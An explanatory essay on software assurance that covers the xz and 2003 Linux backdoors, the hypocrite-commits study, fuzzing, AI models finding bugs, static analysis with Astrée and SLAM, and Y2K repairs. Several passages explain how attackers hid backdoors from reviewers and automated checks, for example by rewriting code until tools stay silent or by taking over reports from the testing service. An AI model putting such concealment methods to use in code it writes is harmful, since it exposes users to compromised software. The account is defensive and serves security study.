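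A reviewer who read all the source code in the repository would therefore have missed the backdoor. Reproducible builds would not have exposed it either. The distributors had built their binaries faithfully from the archive they downloaded, so an independent rebuild from that archive would have reproduced the backdoor. To find it, a reviewer would have had to compare the archive with the repository and explain each difference, which can be laborious. A study in the same Reproducible Builds report tried to match 2,984 Python packages to the exact point in their history that they came from, and the usual method, relying on version labels, failed for about 15% of them.

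Jia Tan also hid one piece of sabotage in ordinary source code. The build used a small test program to check whether the computer supported a security feature called Landlock. Jia Tan added a typo, so the program never compiled and the build always left the feature out. The project's records list Collin as the person who committed the change, and Cox thinks he probably missed the typo.

The backdoor let the attacker run commands on some Linux systems without logging in, through SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Andres Freund, who said he was not a security researcher, describes how he found it. He noticed that SSH logins on a test version of Debian were using a lot of processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. A tool that checks for memory errors had also been giving warnings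 about xz. Freund traced the delay to xz, where the hidden code was searching through tables of function names in memory. He announced the backdoor on 29 March, about five weeks after the release, when the affected versions had mostly reached only test versions of Linux.

### The attempt on Linux

In 2003, an attacker tried to add two lines to the Linux kernel. The lines seemed to check whether a user was the administrator, but they had `=` where a reader would expect `==`. In C, `==` compares two values and `=` replaces one with the other, so the code would have made the user an administrator.

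Linux's developers kept the official history of the code in one system and a public copy in another. An attacker changed only the copy. Wheeler reports that the developers' tools immediately detected a discrepancy between the two, and that the developers quickly recognised the attack when they examined the changed lines.

A mismatch between copies was much better evidence of tampering in 2003 than it would have been for xz, because the xz archive and repository were supposed to differ. The two copies of Linux were supposed to be identical, so any difference was a reason to investigate.

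### Testing reviewers with deliberate flaws

The Underhanded C Contest, which Scott Craver of Binghamton University started in 2005, suggests how hard it can be for a reviewer to find deliberately hidden code without being warned about it. Contestants wrote short, readable programs that secretly did something harmful, and they scored better if the flaw would pass for an honest mistake. The winning program in 2008 blacked out part of an image but left traces from which someone could partly recover it. The 2015 task was to write software for a nuclear disarmament inspection that could be made to give a false result. Linus Åkesson won with a program in which two files gave the same name different meanings, so neither file looked wrong by itself. The contest shows that a short program can mislead a careful reader, but it did not measure how often reviewers miss such flaws.

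In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tried to test real reviewers. They used false names to send Linux maintainers a few small patches that appeared to fix minor bugs but were meant to introduce vulnerabilities. They called these "hypocrite commits" and said they warned the maintainers before anyone could add the faulty code to Linux. Their paper concluded that the attack was practical.

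The experiment is weak evidence for this. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board investigated in 2021 and found that the maintainers had not accepted any harmful patch. The board organised a review of 435 earlier contributions from the university. Reviewers judged 349 correct, but 39 contained errors that still needed fixing. Maintainers had evidently let many ordinary mistakes through, which somewhat supports Wu and Lu's worry.

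Maintainers objected that the researchers had experimented on them without consent, wasted their time and put users at risk. Wu and Lu replied that they were studying the review process and not the people, but people carry out that process. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, stopped accepting contributions from the university. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper. They could have asked the project's leaders for permission without telling the reviewers, as companies do when they test their own security.

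### Searching for an adversary's work

Programmers scatter their mistakes without regard to who will read the code. If a program has 20 similar mistakes spread evenly through it, a reviewer who reads a tenth of the code closely might find two, and can then estimate how many are left. This reasoning fails for a backdoor because an attacker needs only one, and will put it where reviewers are least likely to look, such as in a test file that nobody can read.

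Wheeler notes that automatic tools detect many accidental vulnerabilities because programmers tend to repeat past mistakes. But an attacker can run the same tools first and change the code until they report nothing.

Unlike an ordinary bug, an attacker can interfere with the search. Jia Tan arranged to receive the reports about xz from Google's automated testing service. When warnings about memory errors appeared, Jia Tan published a false fix, then replaced the test files that held the hidden code, claiming the new files would be easier to reproduce. Reviewers normally accept a maintainer's explanation when they are looking for honest mistakes, but to find a backdoor they have to check it independently. This makes the search much slower and is hard to sustain among volunteers who depend on trust.

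Defenders do best with checks that the attacker can't control or predict, such as a comparison with a separately kept copy or with the output of a compiler the defenders choose later. People first noticed a binary that kept growing in the case of Thompson's compiler, a slow login in the case of xz, and a change missing from the official history in the case of Linux. They had no reason to investigate until then. But these are only the attempts that people noticed, and Wheeler warns against assuming that future attackers will make such mistakes.

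## Does automated testing find flaws that human reading misses?

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. It has found tens of thousands of bugs in open-source programs whose code anyone could read. Misleading names and comments don't affect a fuzzer, because it runs the code without interpreting its meaning. For the same reason, it can't check whether the program's answers make sense.

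### How a fuzzer gets deep into a program

The simplest fuzzer feeds a program random bytes. Most programs reject these immediately, so the fuzzer never tests the code behind the first few checks. A coverage-guided fuzzer gets further by keeping the inputs that reach new code:

```
pool = a few ordinary inputs
repeat:
    take an input from the pool and change a copy at random
    run the program on the copy
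    if the program fails, report the copy
    if the copy reached new code, add it to the pool
```

American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), by Michal Zalewski of Google, popularized this method. While compiling the program, AFL adds instructions that record which branches each run takes. This is called instrumentation.

The university tutorial *Tut10* starts AFL on the input `AAAA` and waits for it to find a crashing input that begins with `HI!`. Suppose the program checks the characters one at a time, and each run changes one of the four bytes to a random value. Each run then has a 1 in 1,024 (4 × 256) chance of changing the first byte to `H`. An input starting with `H` passes the first check and runs new code, so AFL keeps it and can try to find the `I` next. If AFL always worked from its best input, it would need about 3,000 runs to find all three characters. Guessing all three at once would take about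 16.8 million runs.

This method fails if the program checks for one exact 32-bit value in a single step:

```c
if (value == 0x5A17C3E9)
    crash();
```

Only one of the 4,294,967,296 possible four-byte values passes the check. An input with three of the four bytes right runs the same code as an input with none right, so the fuzzer discards it. Even if every run put a new random number in the right place, the average wait at 1,000 runs a second would be about 50 days. For a 64-bit value, it would be about 585 million years.

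If the instrumentation splits a four-byte comparison into four one-byte comparisons, each with its own branch, a fuzzer can find the expected value byte by byte, in about 4,000 runs. Other fuzzers record the number that the program compares with the input, then copy it into the next input.

Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, like x in algebra, instead of guessing it. It collects the conditions that lead to a particular line and uses a solver to look for an input that meets them. The condition above is trivial to solve. But a program with thirty independent `if` statements in a row has more than a billion paths, and no solver can reverse a good cryptographic hash. An attacker who protects a backdoor with a strong password and stores only the password's hash can therefore defeat all of these methods.

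### Fuzzing on a large scale

Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source programs. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that after five months the service was processing 10 trillion inputs a day for 47 projects and had found more than 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities. By May 2025 it had found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects, according to *OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects*.

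Heartbleed was a missing length check that OpenSSL's reviewers overlooked for two years. A year after the bug became public, Böck (2015), in *How Heartbleed could've been found*, tested whether fuzzing could have found it by running the fuzzer AFL on the last vulnerable version. AFL could only change files, so Böck wrote a small program in which two copies of OpenSSL connected to each other, with the first message read from a file. After about six hours, AFL produced a crash in the function with the Heartbleed bug.

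The starting file contained an ordinary opening message, which AFL had to change into the type that triggers Heartbleed. This was fairly easy because the first byte gives the message's type. Many different false lengths then expose the bug, so AFL did not have to find an exact value.

The fuzzer also needed a way to detect the error. A program that reads past the end of a piece of memory usually gets whatever data is there instead of crashing. Böck therefore compiled OpenSSL with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it uses memory it shouldn't. AddressSanitizer makes programs run about 1.8 times slower, while the older tool Valgrind makes them about 20 times slower, which is too slow for millions of runs.

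Böck knew which bug he was looking for, but tried to use a set-up that someone who didn't know might have chosen. He also notes that AFL was little known when Heartbleed became public, and probably not yet good enough to find it so easily. The experiment shows that a general-purpose fuzzer could find the bug, but not that OpenSSL's developers had neglected an obvious tool. Readers told Böck that engineers at Codenomicon, who found Heartbleed independently of Google, had used a fuzzer designed for the protocol.

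### When a fuzzer finds nothing

Böck ran the same test on the newest version of OpenSSL and found nothing. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a way to interpret such a result from ecology. Ecologists who catch insects in a rainforest want to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a new species. In fuzzing, each input is like an insect, and the path it takes through the program or the error it exposes is like its species.

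The estimate, which ecologists took from work by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is very simple:

chance that the next input shows something new ≈ (species seen exactly once) / (inputs so far)

If a fuzzer has run a million inputs and 20 paths have appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next input will take a new path is 20 in a million. The reasoning is that any of the million inputs could have come last. The last input would have discovered a new path only if no other input took the same one, which is true of 20 of the million.

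Because a vulnerability would also count as something new, the chance that the next input exposes one is no higher than the chance that it reveals anything new. Lee and Böhme, in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, suggest stopping the fuzzer when the estimated chance of finding something new drops below a chosen threshold. Böhme gives the example of a client who demands a chance of at most 1 in 100 million. At that limit, a fuzzer running 1,000 inputs a second would still find something new about every 28 hours if the rate stayed constant.

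The formula assumes that inputs are independent, but AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that worked. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, and still found them reasonably accurate.

The estimate applies only to attackers who search by fuzzing, not to those who read the code. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes it as the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the tester missed, provided that the attacker has no better fuzzer and no more resources than the tester.

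Adding machines to automated testing brings diminishing returns. Böhme and Falk, in *Fuzzing*, found that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but that each additional bug within the same time might require doubling the number of machines. At that rate, ten more bugs a day would take 1,024 times as many machines. Fuzzers find the easiest bugs first, and the inputs that trigger the rest are increasingly rare. An attacker can therefore cheaply find most of the bugs that a large company's fuzzers have found, so the company needs to fix them quickly and will struggle to get far ahead by buying more machines.

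### The frame with 65,536 slices

FFmpeg, a library that most large video services rely on, is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in it that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years.

The H.264 video format divides each frame into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and groups the squares into slices. When FFmpeg smooths the edge of a square, it may need pixels from the neighbouring square, but only if both belong to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table of which slice each square belongs to. Before decoding starts, it fills the table with a marker that means "no slice". The programmer wrote this marker as −1, which sets every bit to one, so it becomes 65,535 in the table's 16-bit unsigned entries.

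FFmpeg numbers slices from zero, so a slice has the same number as the marker, 65,535, only if the frame has at least 65,536 slices. In such a frame, a square in slice 65,535 can lie next to a position outside the picture, where the table still contains the marker. Because the two numbers match, FFmpeg treats the missing neighbour as real, writes outside its memory and crashes.

Real video has only a handful of slices per frame. An ordinary high-definition frame has 8,160 squares, and 65,536 slices that don't overlap would need at least 4,096 × 4,096 pixels. A fuzzer that starts with normal video must therefore add tens of thousands of valid slices, and coverage does little to guide it there, because FFmpeg runs the same code for the thousandth slice as for the tenth. AFL keeps a rough count of how often each branch runs, but its highest category is 128 or more, so it records hundreds of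 slices the same way as tens of thousands.

A reader of the code can find the problem by asking what 65,535 means in this table and whether a real slice could have that number. One could, because the slice counter has 32 bits and no upper limit. A video that crashes FFmpeg confirms the problem but isn't needed to find it. AddressSanitizer makes such confirmation reliable, and Carlini and colleagues had no false positives in FFmpeg.

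The marker dates from 2003, and a 2010 code change made it dangerous. Several hundred runs of the model over FFmpeg found this bug and several others, at a cost of about $10,000. An attacker can use this bug to write only a few bytes and would probably struggle to do more than crash the program, so it isn't among the most serious flaws.

### Fuzzing code that nobody had fuzzed

To fuzz a library, somebody has to write a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's data to particular functions. Böck's harness, for example, connected two copies of OpenSSL. Code that no harness calls goes untested, no matter how many machines run the fuzzer.

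In late 2024, Google reported that language models had written fuzzing harnesses that reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 OSS-Fuzz projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. The new harnesses exposed 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One, in OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades, and Google believes the existing harnesses could not have found it.

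A statistical estimate does not reveal this problem. A fuzzer whose harness reaches only 77 lines soon stops finding anything new, so the estimated chance of a discovery becomes very small even though most of the program is untested.

Running a line of code in a test doesn't show that it's free of flaws, either. In the library cJSON, an AI-written harness exposed a vulnerability in a function that already had a human-written harness. The same lines can behave differently with other settings or after other calls. Harnesses can also be faulty. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes an OpenSSL bug about 25 years old that surfaced when somebody repaired a broken harness.

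### Wrong answers without a crash

A fuzzer that reaches a bug still needs an oracle, meaning some way to recognise that the program has failed. Crashes and memory errors are convenient because they count as failures in almost any program, but a wrong answer can be recognised only if somebody knows the right one.

matklad (2026), in *Finding Bugs*, gives an example from a Rust library that searches text for patterns. The pattern `.abb|b` means "any character followed by abb, or b alone". In the text `zabb`, the library should match all four letters, but an older version returned just `b`. Nothing crashed, and another programmer's fuzzer missed the bug because it had no oracle. matklad wrote a fuzzer that compared the library's answers with known right ones. It found a different bug first and then this one. matklad admits that this is weak evidence for fuzzing in general, since he knew which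 bug he was looking for.

A second program that does the same job can also serve as an oracle. The Fuzzing Project describes how Böck found wrong arithmetic in OpenSSL by giving the same numbers to OpenSSL and another library and making the test crash if the results differed. Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, tests compilers in a similar way.

When there is no second program to compare against, a tester can check a general rule, for example that decompressing a compressed file must give back the original. Anthropic had an AI agent write tests of this kind for popular Python libraries, including NumPy and Pandas, and the agent found hundreds of potential bugs. Such a rule can also be treated as a theorem to prove, as in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

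Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, which it defines as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work. In code review, the model reads the code and looks for flaws. In an informal proof, the model tries to show in writing that the code always obeys a rule, and a step that fails points to a bug. The other two methods are symbolic execution and fuzzing with checks that the model writes.

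*Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports how many of 21 logic bugs the model Mythos 5 found using different methods. Developers had already fixed the bugs, which were in SQLite, a widely used database, and three libraries for compression and images. The model had three attempts at each bug with each method. When researchers told it which rule the code broke, it found all 21 with proofs, 20 with code review, 13 with symbolic execution and only one with fuzzing. Without hints, it found 11 with code review and eight with proofs.

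Knowing the rule evidently made a large difference, although the rule also narrows where to look. The very poor result for fuzzing is harder to interpret. The model may have written weak checks, or the fuzzer may rarely have generated an input that broke the rule. The choice of bugs may also have put fuzzing at a disadvantage, because developers had fuzzed SQLite for years and the bugs left in it were probably ones that fuzzers find difficult. Mythos 5.2 found 15 bugs without hints. However, the set of bugs is small, and newer models have memorized some of the old ones, which makes their higher scores less impressive.

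Memory can't explain the 127 previously unknown bugs among the 316 that the study found outside the test set. In separate work, proofs exposed more than 100 errors in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel. In one error, dating from 2020, the verifier had established that a 64-bit memory address was not zero and wrongly applied this to a comparison of only 32 bits. The number 4,294,967,296 is not zero, for example, but its lower 32 bits are. The verifier could therefore approve a program that read memory unsafely, and a user could exploit this to gain more privileges. The verifier doesn't crash when this happens but approves the program as usual, so a tester has to know that the approval is wrong.

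Human experts still had to check some of the findings. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that reads memory after releasing it, although Rust's compiler should reject such programs. Carlini is not a Rust expert, so he asked expert Rust developers to verify the example before he reported it.

### Which flaws suit testing, and which need understanding?

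Fuzzing works best on mistakes that many inputs can trigger and that cause a detectable failure, such as a missing length check in code that reads files or messages. People are bad at finding these because they have to stay suspicious through thousands of routine lines. For example, reviewers missed Heartbleed for two years, and the fuzzer AFL found it in six hours.

Understanding the code works better than automated testing when a flaw is triggered only by a rare combination of values and no new code runs on the way to it, as in FFmpeg, or when the program gives a wrong answer that looks normal. AI models can do this as well as people, and the strongest recent evidence comes from them. Human reviewers had also missed the FFmpeg bug and the errors in the eBPF verifier.

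Fuzzers can find many bugs of the second kind once somebody understands the code well enough to write a better harness or oracle. A programmer who knows that two libraries must give the same result can have a machine compare their results millions of times, without guessing which numbers will cause trouble.

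## Can one property be checked across millions of lines without understanding the rest?

Fuzzing shows what a program does only on the inputs tested. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can cover every possible input, though usually for only one kind of mistake. In 2003, researchers in Paris used it to prove that the Airbus A340's main flight-control software, 132,000 lines of C, never divides by zero or writes outside the bounds of an array.

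### What Rice's theorem rules out

An ideal analyser would take any program and say correctly whether it can ever divide by zero. Nobody can build one. Suppose it existed, and take any program that contains no division. Add a division by zero as its last line. The new program divides by zero exactly when the old one finishes, so the analyser could tell us whether any such program ever finishes. Alan Turing's work of the 1930s showed that no algorithm can do this for every program. (Leaving out division changes nothing, because a program can divide by subtracting repeatedly.)

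Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. A property concerns behaviour if any two programs that always give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. The number of lines in a program is not such a property, and a tool can count them. Brown University teaches a proof similar to the division example.

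The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle a tool could check them all, but a program with just 100 bytes of data has up to 2⁸⁰⁰ states.

A tool can still be right about one particular program. Wellesley College's *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007) lists two practical responses: restrict the programs, or accept approximate answers that err on the safe side. A sound analyser takes the second approach. It never misses a violation of the property it checks, but it warns whenever it can't rule one out, so some warnings may be false alarms about errors that can't happen.

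### One loop by hand

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s, replaces a variable's exact value with a simpler description that covers every value it could have. The simplest description is an interval, a lowest and a highest value. Here is a program to analyse:

```c
int t[10];
int i = 0;
while (i < 10) {
    t[i] = 0;
    i = i + 1;
}
t[i - 1] = 1;
```

The table `t` has ten entries, numbered 0 to 9, and the analyser has to show that the program never writes to any other position.

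The first time round, `i` enters the loop as 0 and leaves the body as 1. At the top of the loop it can therefore be anything from 0 to 1, then from 0 to 2, and so on. Continuing like this would take a billion steps for a loop that runs a billion times. The analyser instead notices that the upper limit keeps rising and raises it at once to the largest possible value, 2,147,483,647. This is called widening, and it is only a guess until the analyser has checked it:

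| Place in the program | Possible values of `i` |
|---|---|
| Top of the loop | 0 to 2,147,483,647 |
| Inside the loop, after the test `i < 10` | 0 to 9 |
| After adding one | 1 to 10 |
| After the loop, where `i` is at least 10 | 10 to 2,147,483,647 |

The guess includes both the starting value, 0, and the values that return to the top, 1 to 10. It therefore holds however many times the loop runs, and `t[i]` is safe. But the last line writes to position `i - 1`, which the analyser can only limit to between 9 and 2,147,483,646, so it raises an alarm. The alarm is false because `i` is always 10 at that point.

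One more step, called narrowing, removes it. Only 0 and the values from 1 to 10 can reach the top of the loop, so the analyser can tighten the first row to the range 0 to 10. After the loop, `i` must be exactly 10, so the last line writes to position 9. If the programmer had typed `i <= 10` by mistake, the range inside the loop would be 0 to 10, and the alarm about `t[i]` would rightly remain.

Narrowing does not always work. Control software often contains steps like `x = 0.9 * x + 35`, repeated for as long as the machine runs. If `x` starts at 0, it rises towards 350 but never passes it. Once an analyser has widened the limit to infinity, narrowing cannot lower it, because 0.9 times infinity plus 35 is still infinity. In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003) made widening try a series of thresholds before infinity. If `x` is at most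 1,000, the next value is at most 0.9 × 1,000 + 35 = 935, so `x` never exceeds 1,000. This bound is loose, but it is enough to rule out an overflow.

### Flight-control software

Astrée, the analyser that Blanchet and colleagues built, checks C programs for run-time errors such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow and out-of-bounds array access. The team refined it on a program that had run for ten years without such an error, so they could assume every alarm was false. The refinements cut the number of false alarms on their main program from 1,200 to 11, or to 3 on some versions. A run took 1 hour 40 minutes, or 40 minutes if it reused results from an earlier run.

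That program had 132,000 lines, as did the A340 software on which the team reached zero alarms in November 2003. The A340 proof took 1 hour 20 minutes on an ordinary PC, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. The team then extended the tool for the A380, and Airbus was using it by the end of 2004, a few months before the aircraft's first flight. Cousot (2007) put the A380's main flight-control software at a million lines.

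A false-alarm rate close to zero matters because somebody has to examine every alarm. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that a rate of 5% on a few hundred thousand lines would mean several person-years of checking by hand.

The code suited the method unusually well. A tool had generated most of it from control engineers' diagrams, so the same patterns recurred, and a single refinement could remove dozens or hundreds of alarms. The whole program was one endless loop that read the inputs, computed the outputs and waited for the next clock tick. It allocated no extra memory while running, and no function called itself, so Astrée could identify all the variables in advance. But the code was also hard to analyse, because about 10,000 variables kept their values from one pass of the loop to the next. Although no person had to understand the whole program, Astrée had to process all of it, since ignoring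 any part would have raised false alarms.

People did have to understand the places where the analysis failed. In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris describe reducing the alarms on an Airbus control program of about 200,000 lines from 467 to 327, then to 11, and finally to none. Each run took six hours. The first reduction needed a new option from Astrée's developers. The second came mainly from a function that estimates values between the entries of a table and divides by the gap between two neighbouring entries. Suppose the entries are 0, 10, 25 and 45. The lower neighbour is between 0 and 25 and the upper one between 10 and 45, so an analyser that keeps only these ranges cannot rule out a gap of zero. Delmas and Souyris set Astrée to analyse each position separately. The gaps are then 10, 15 and 20, and the alarm disappears.

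One of the last 11 alarms was real. The code checked that two hardware readings were at least 25, then divided by their sum. But it read the hardware again for the division, and by then both readings could have dropped to zero. A human reviewer who saw the check just above the division would probably have been satisfied.

The method has had less success with software that runs several tasks side by side. Researchers built a version called AstréeA for one such program, 1.6 million lines of Airbus code. After four years it could analyse the whole program but still raised many alarms, according to ANR's *INS*.

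### Giving up soundness

Most programs are much less regular, and their owners won't spend months tuning an analyser. Coverity, a company that began selling a research tool in 2002, deliberately gave up soundness. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* explains that the tool looks for as many bugs as it can and skips whatever it handles badly, sometimes entire files. By December 2009, about 700 customers with a total of more than a billion lines of code had licensed it.

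Customers tended to ignore Coverity's tool if more than 30% of its warnings were false. Coverity aimed for less than 20% and usually chose to miss bugs rather than raise more false alarms. Programmers also dismissed real bugs they did not understand. One insisted that C allows a program to write one place past the end of an array. Coverity could find concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, but for years it left out checks for them because it could not explain the errors to many users.

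Simple checks sometimes found the worst bugs. In the X Window System, which displays windows on Unix computers, somebody had typed `geteuid == 0` instead of `geteuid() == 0`, which checks whether the user is the administrator. Without the parentheses, the code compares the function's address with zero, which never matches. The mistake let any local user take control of the machine. A Coverity developer had written the check that caught it as a way to learn the tool.

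A clean report from an unsound tool is weak evidence that the code is correct, because missed bugs and correct code both produce no warning. For example, a mistake in Coverity's early research version made it ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months.

Facebook's experience with its analyser Infer suggests that timing can matter as much as accuracy. At first Infer ran every night, and its developers assigned the bugs it found to suitable programmers. The developers believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false, yet programmers fixed almost none of them. When Infer began to post the results of the same analysis as comments on each change during code review, the fix rate rose to over 70%, according to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*. Programmers said that they were already thinking about the code then, and that the bug was more likely to be theirs.

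A fix rate shows how useful programmers find the reports, not what share of the bugs the tool finds. The rate for data races, a type of concurrency error, was only about 50%, but programmers valued those reports because the errors are hard to track down. Infer's developers had hoped to prove code free of data races. They gave that up when the Android team, which was about to let hundreds of classes run concurrently, needed a working tool within months.

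Facebook's analysers handle large codebases by analysing each function separately and storing a short summary, such as "may return nothing", for use wherever other code calls that function. One of them, Zoncolan, looks for ways that untrusted text could reach a sensitive operation, and it can analyse 100 million lines in under 30 minutes. Over six months, it detected 43% of the severe security bugs that Facebook found. Facebook also knew of about 11 bugs that Zoncolan should have reported but didn't, though it could count only those found in another way.

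### One interface with written rules

Drivers, the programs that operate particular pieces of hardware, caused 85% of crashes in Windows XP, according to *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006). Many companies write drivers, but drivers of the same kind use the same interface to Windows, so Microsoft could write down the interface's rules once and check thousands of drivers against them.

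One rule concerns locks, which stop two parts of the system from changing the same data at once. A driver must acquire and release a lock in strict alternation, as this one does:

```c
if (x > 0)
    acquire(lock);
count = count + 1;
if (x > 0)
    release(lock);
```

Microsoft's analysis engine, SLAM, begins by tracking only whether the driver holds the lock. It finds a path that skips the first call and makes the second, which breaks the rule. It then checks whether the real program could follow that path and finds that it couldn't, because `x` would have to be both positive and not positive. SLAM adds `x > 0` to the facts it tracks and starts again, and this time it proves that the driver obeys the rule. SLAM makes such refinements automatically, whereas Airbus needed people to make them, although SLAM might in theory go on refining forever.

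Microsoft ran the resulting tool, Static Driver Verifier, on its Windows 7 drivers after running all its other tools, and still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. According to *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, 90% of the violations the tool flagged in an older type of driver were real, and 98% in a newer type. The designers of the newer drivers' interface had tried to change it wherever a rule was awkward to write down.

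SLAM could not handle programs of hundreds of thousands of lines. The largest driver in one test of 100 had about 30,000 lines. To keep the task small, Microsoft replaced the rest of Windows with simplified models written by hand, so a proof about a driver depends on those models being right. According to *Static Driver Verifier Concepts*, Microsoft no longer supports the tool and now recommends CodeQL, which lets people search code as if it were a database.

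### How far a proof of one property reaches

The A340 proof means that the analysed code never has a run-time error, provided that the analyser's assumptions hold. Users supply some of these assumptions. Delmas and Souyris had to state the range of every hardware input and limit the main loop to 3.6 million iterations, and they removed some assembly routines or rewrote them in C. If a sensor delivers a value outside its stated range, the proof no longer applies.

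The proof also does not show that the software flies the aircraft correctly. Code that moves a rudder the wrong way can be free of run-time errors. Thompson's altered `login` can be too, since it accepts an extra password without breaking any rule of C. Even the bug in `midpoint` is legal C, because the language allows unsigned numbers to wrap round. Astrée would report it only if the user turned on an optional rule against wrapping. Proving that a program does everything it should takes a full specification and much more work.

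Unlike the other methods, though, a sound analyser stops warning only when the code really has the property it checks. Attackers therefore gain nothing by rewriting malicious code until the warnings stop.

A static analyser's guarantee holds only if the analyser itself is correct, and even a sound method can be implemented incorrectly. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, for example, is a static analyser that tracks the possible values in each register, and it is error-prone. An analyser is therefore part of the trusted computing base, along with the compiler and the processor.

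A model could help more safely with tuning. If it wrongly set Astrée to analyze some cases separately, the analysis would take longer, but the proof would still be valid. If it supplied a wrong range for a sensor, or classified a real alarm as false, the proof would be invalid, with no warning, so someone would have to check those decisions independently.

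## What did the year 2000 repairs show about auditing every system for one flaw?

In the late 1990s, governments and companies searched their software for one known flaw, with a fixed deadline. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, describes the problem as "not technically challenging" but "massive and complex".

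### A subtraction that goes wrong

Suppose a bank makes a loan in July 1998 that runs until July 2005. To find its length, a program subtracts one year from the other:

- with four digits, 2005 − 1998 = 7
- with two digits, 05 − 98 = −93

One program might then calculate interest for minus 93 years, another might drop the minus sign, and a third might crash. When a program compares dates, a credit card valid until 00 seems to have expired almost a century ago. A program that mistakes 2000 for 1900 also leaves out 29 February, because 1900 was not a leap year.

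Programmers left the century out of dates to save memory. In the early 1960s, memory cost about a dollar per byte, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a February 1999 report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Programmers knew about the defect but did not expect their programs to last until 2000. Later programs kept the two-digit format so that they could exchange data with the old ones.

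Some failures were due well before 31 December 1999. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, recalls working in 1986 for a bank that was installing an accounting package with two-digit years. The bank's computer security manager pointed out that 180-day deposits would fail 180 days before the new century, then 90-day deposits, and finally ordinary accounts. Senior managers replied angrily that the board had approved the plan. The security manager resigned, and the bank later spent a fortune on repairs.

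### Why a known flaw was hard to find

The repair was simple in principle, since a programmer only had to add the century to every two-digit year, but those years were hard to find because nothing in a program marks a number as a year. A property checker like Astrée can find every division in a C program because C has a symbol for it, whereas `T = B - A` could subtract years, prices or lengths of cable. Programmers had named their date fields however they liked, so a search for the word "date" found only the fields with obvious names. The Senate committee counted more than 500 programming languages in use, cited an estimate of 36 million programs, and concluded that the search would be difficult to automate.

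Some programs had no source code left to search. Many government systems were 20 to 25 years old and poorly documented. GAO told agencies to list the systems they could not repair because the source code or documentation was missing.

Computer chips inside other equipment were harder still to check. The New York Review of Books put their number at about 50 billion, in everything from medical devices to factory controls. Most owners could not read or change the code on a chip, and often could not easily reach the chip itself. Experts projected in late 1998 that 2–3% of these chips would fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 lowered the figure to 0.001%. For 50 billion chips, that means half a million failures instead of at least a billion. The economist John Quiggin thinks people could have worked this out in advance. He points out in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that many devices lose the date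 whenever someone changes the battery, so a device that needed the right date would already have failed.

An organisation could also repair all its own programs and still receive bad dates from someone else. *Strategies for Solving the Y2K Problem* recommends a "bridging program" that converts each incoming file. Joel Willemssen of the GAO reported in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) that part of a system for tracking nuclear material at Oak Ridge, a US government site, began labelling files with four-digit years after the date change. The software that transferred the files was built for two-digit years, so without a conversion the transfer failed. Either format would have worked if both parts had used it. The Senate committee found that it was often unclear who was responsible for the connections between federal, state and local systems.

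### From inventory to contingency plan

GAO's guide tells agencies to first make their managers aware of the problem and then inventory their systems. Many organisations found that their inventory was inaccurate or that they had none. Agencies then had to rank their systems by how much damage a failure would do and how soon it would happen. The guide assumes that an agency might not have time to repair everything.

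The permanent repair was to expand every year to four digits. This meant changing the files and databases as well as every program that used them. The quicker repair was windowing, which leaves the stored data alone and guesses the century whenever a program reads a year:

```c
int full_year(int yy)    /* yy is from 0 to 99 */
{
    if (yy < 50)
        return 2000 + yy;
    return 1900 + yy;
}
```

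The program now calculates the loan correctly because it reads 05 as 2005 and 98 as 1998. Another fix was to subtract 28 from every year, so 2000 became 1972. The calendar repeats after 28 years, so both years began on the same day of the week and were leap years.

Testing came next, and GAO expected it to take more than half of the money and staff. Testers set the clocks forward to see how a program behaved after the date change. They needed separate computers for this, since a test on a live system could fill its records with false dates. They also had to test programs together, because two repaired programs could still use different date formats. GAO estimated that formal testing finds 80–90% of software errors and that the rest appear in use.

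The repairs and tests caused failures of their own. In Manatee County, Florida, changes meant to fix the date problem put the wrong data on water bills, and 20,000 customers got their corrected bills a month late. The emergency telephone system in Charlotte, North Carolina, broke down during a test three days before the new year.

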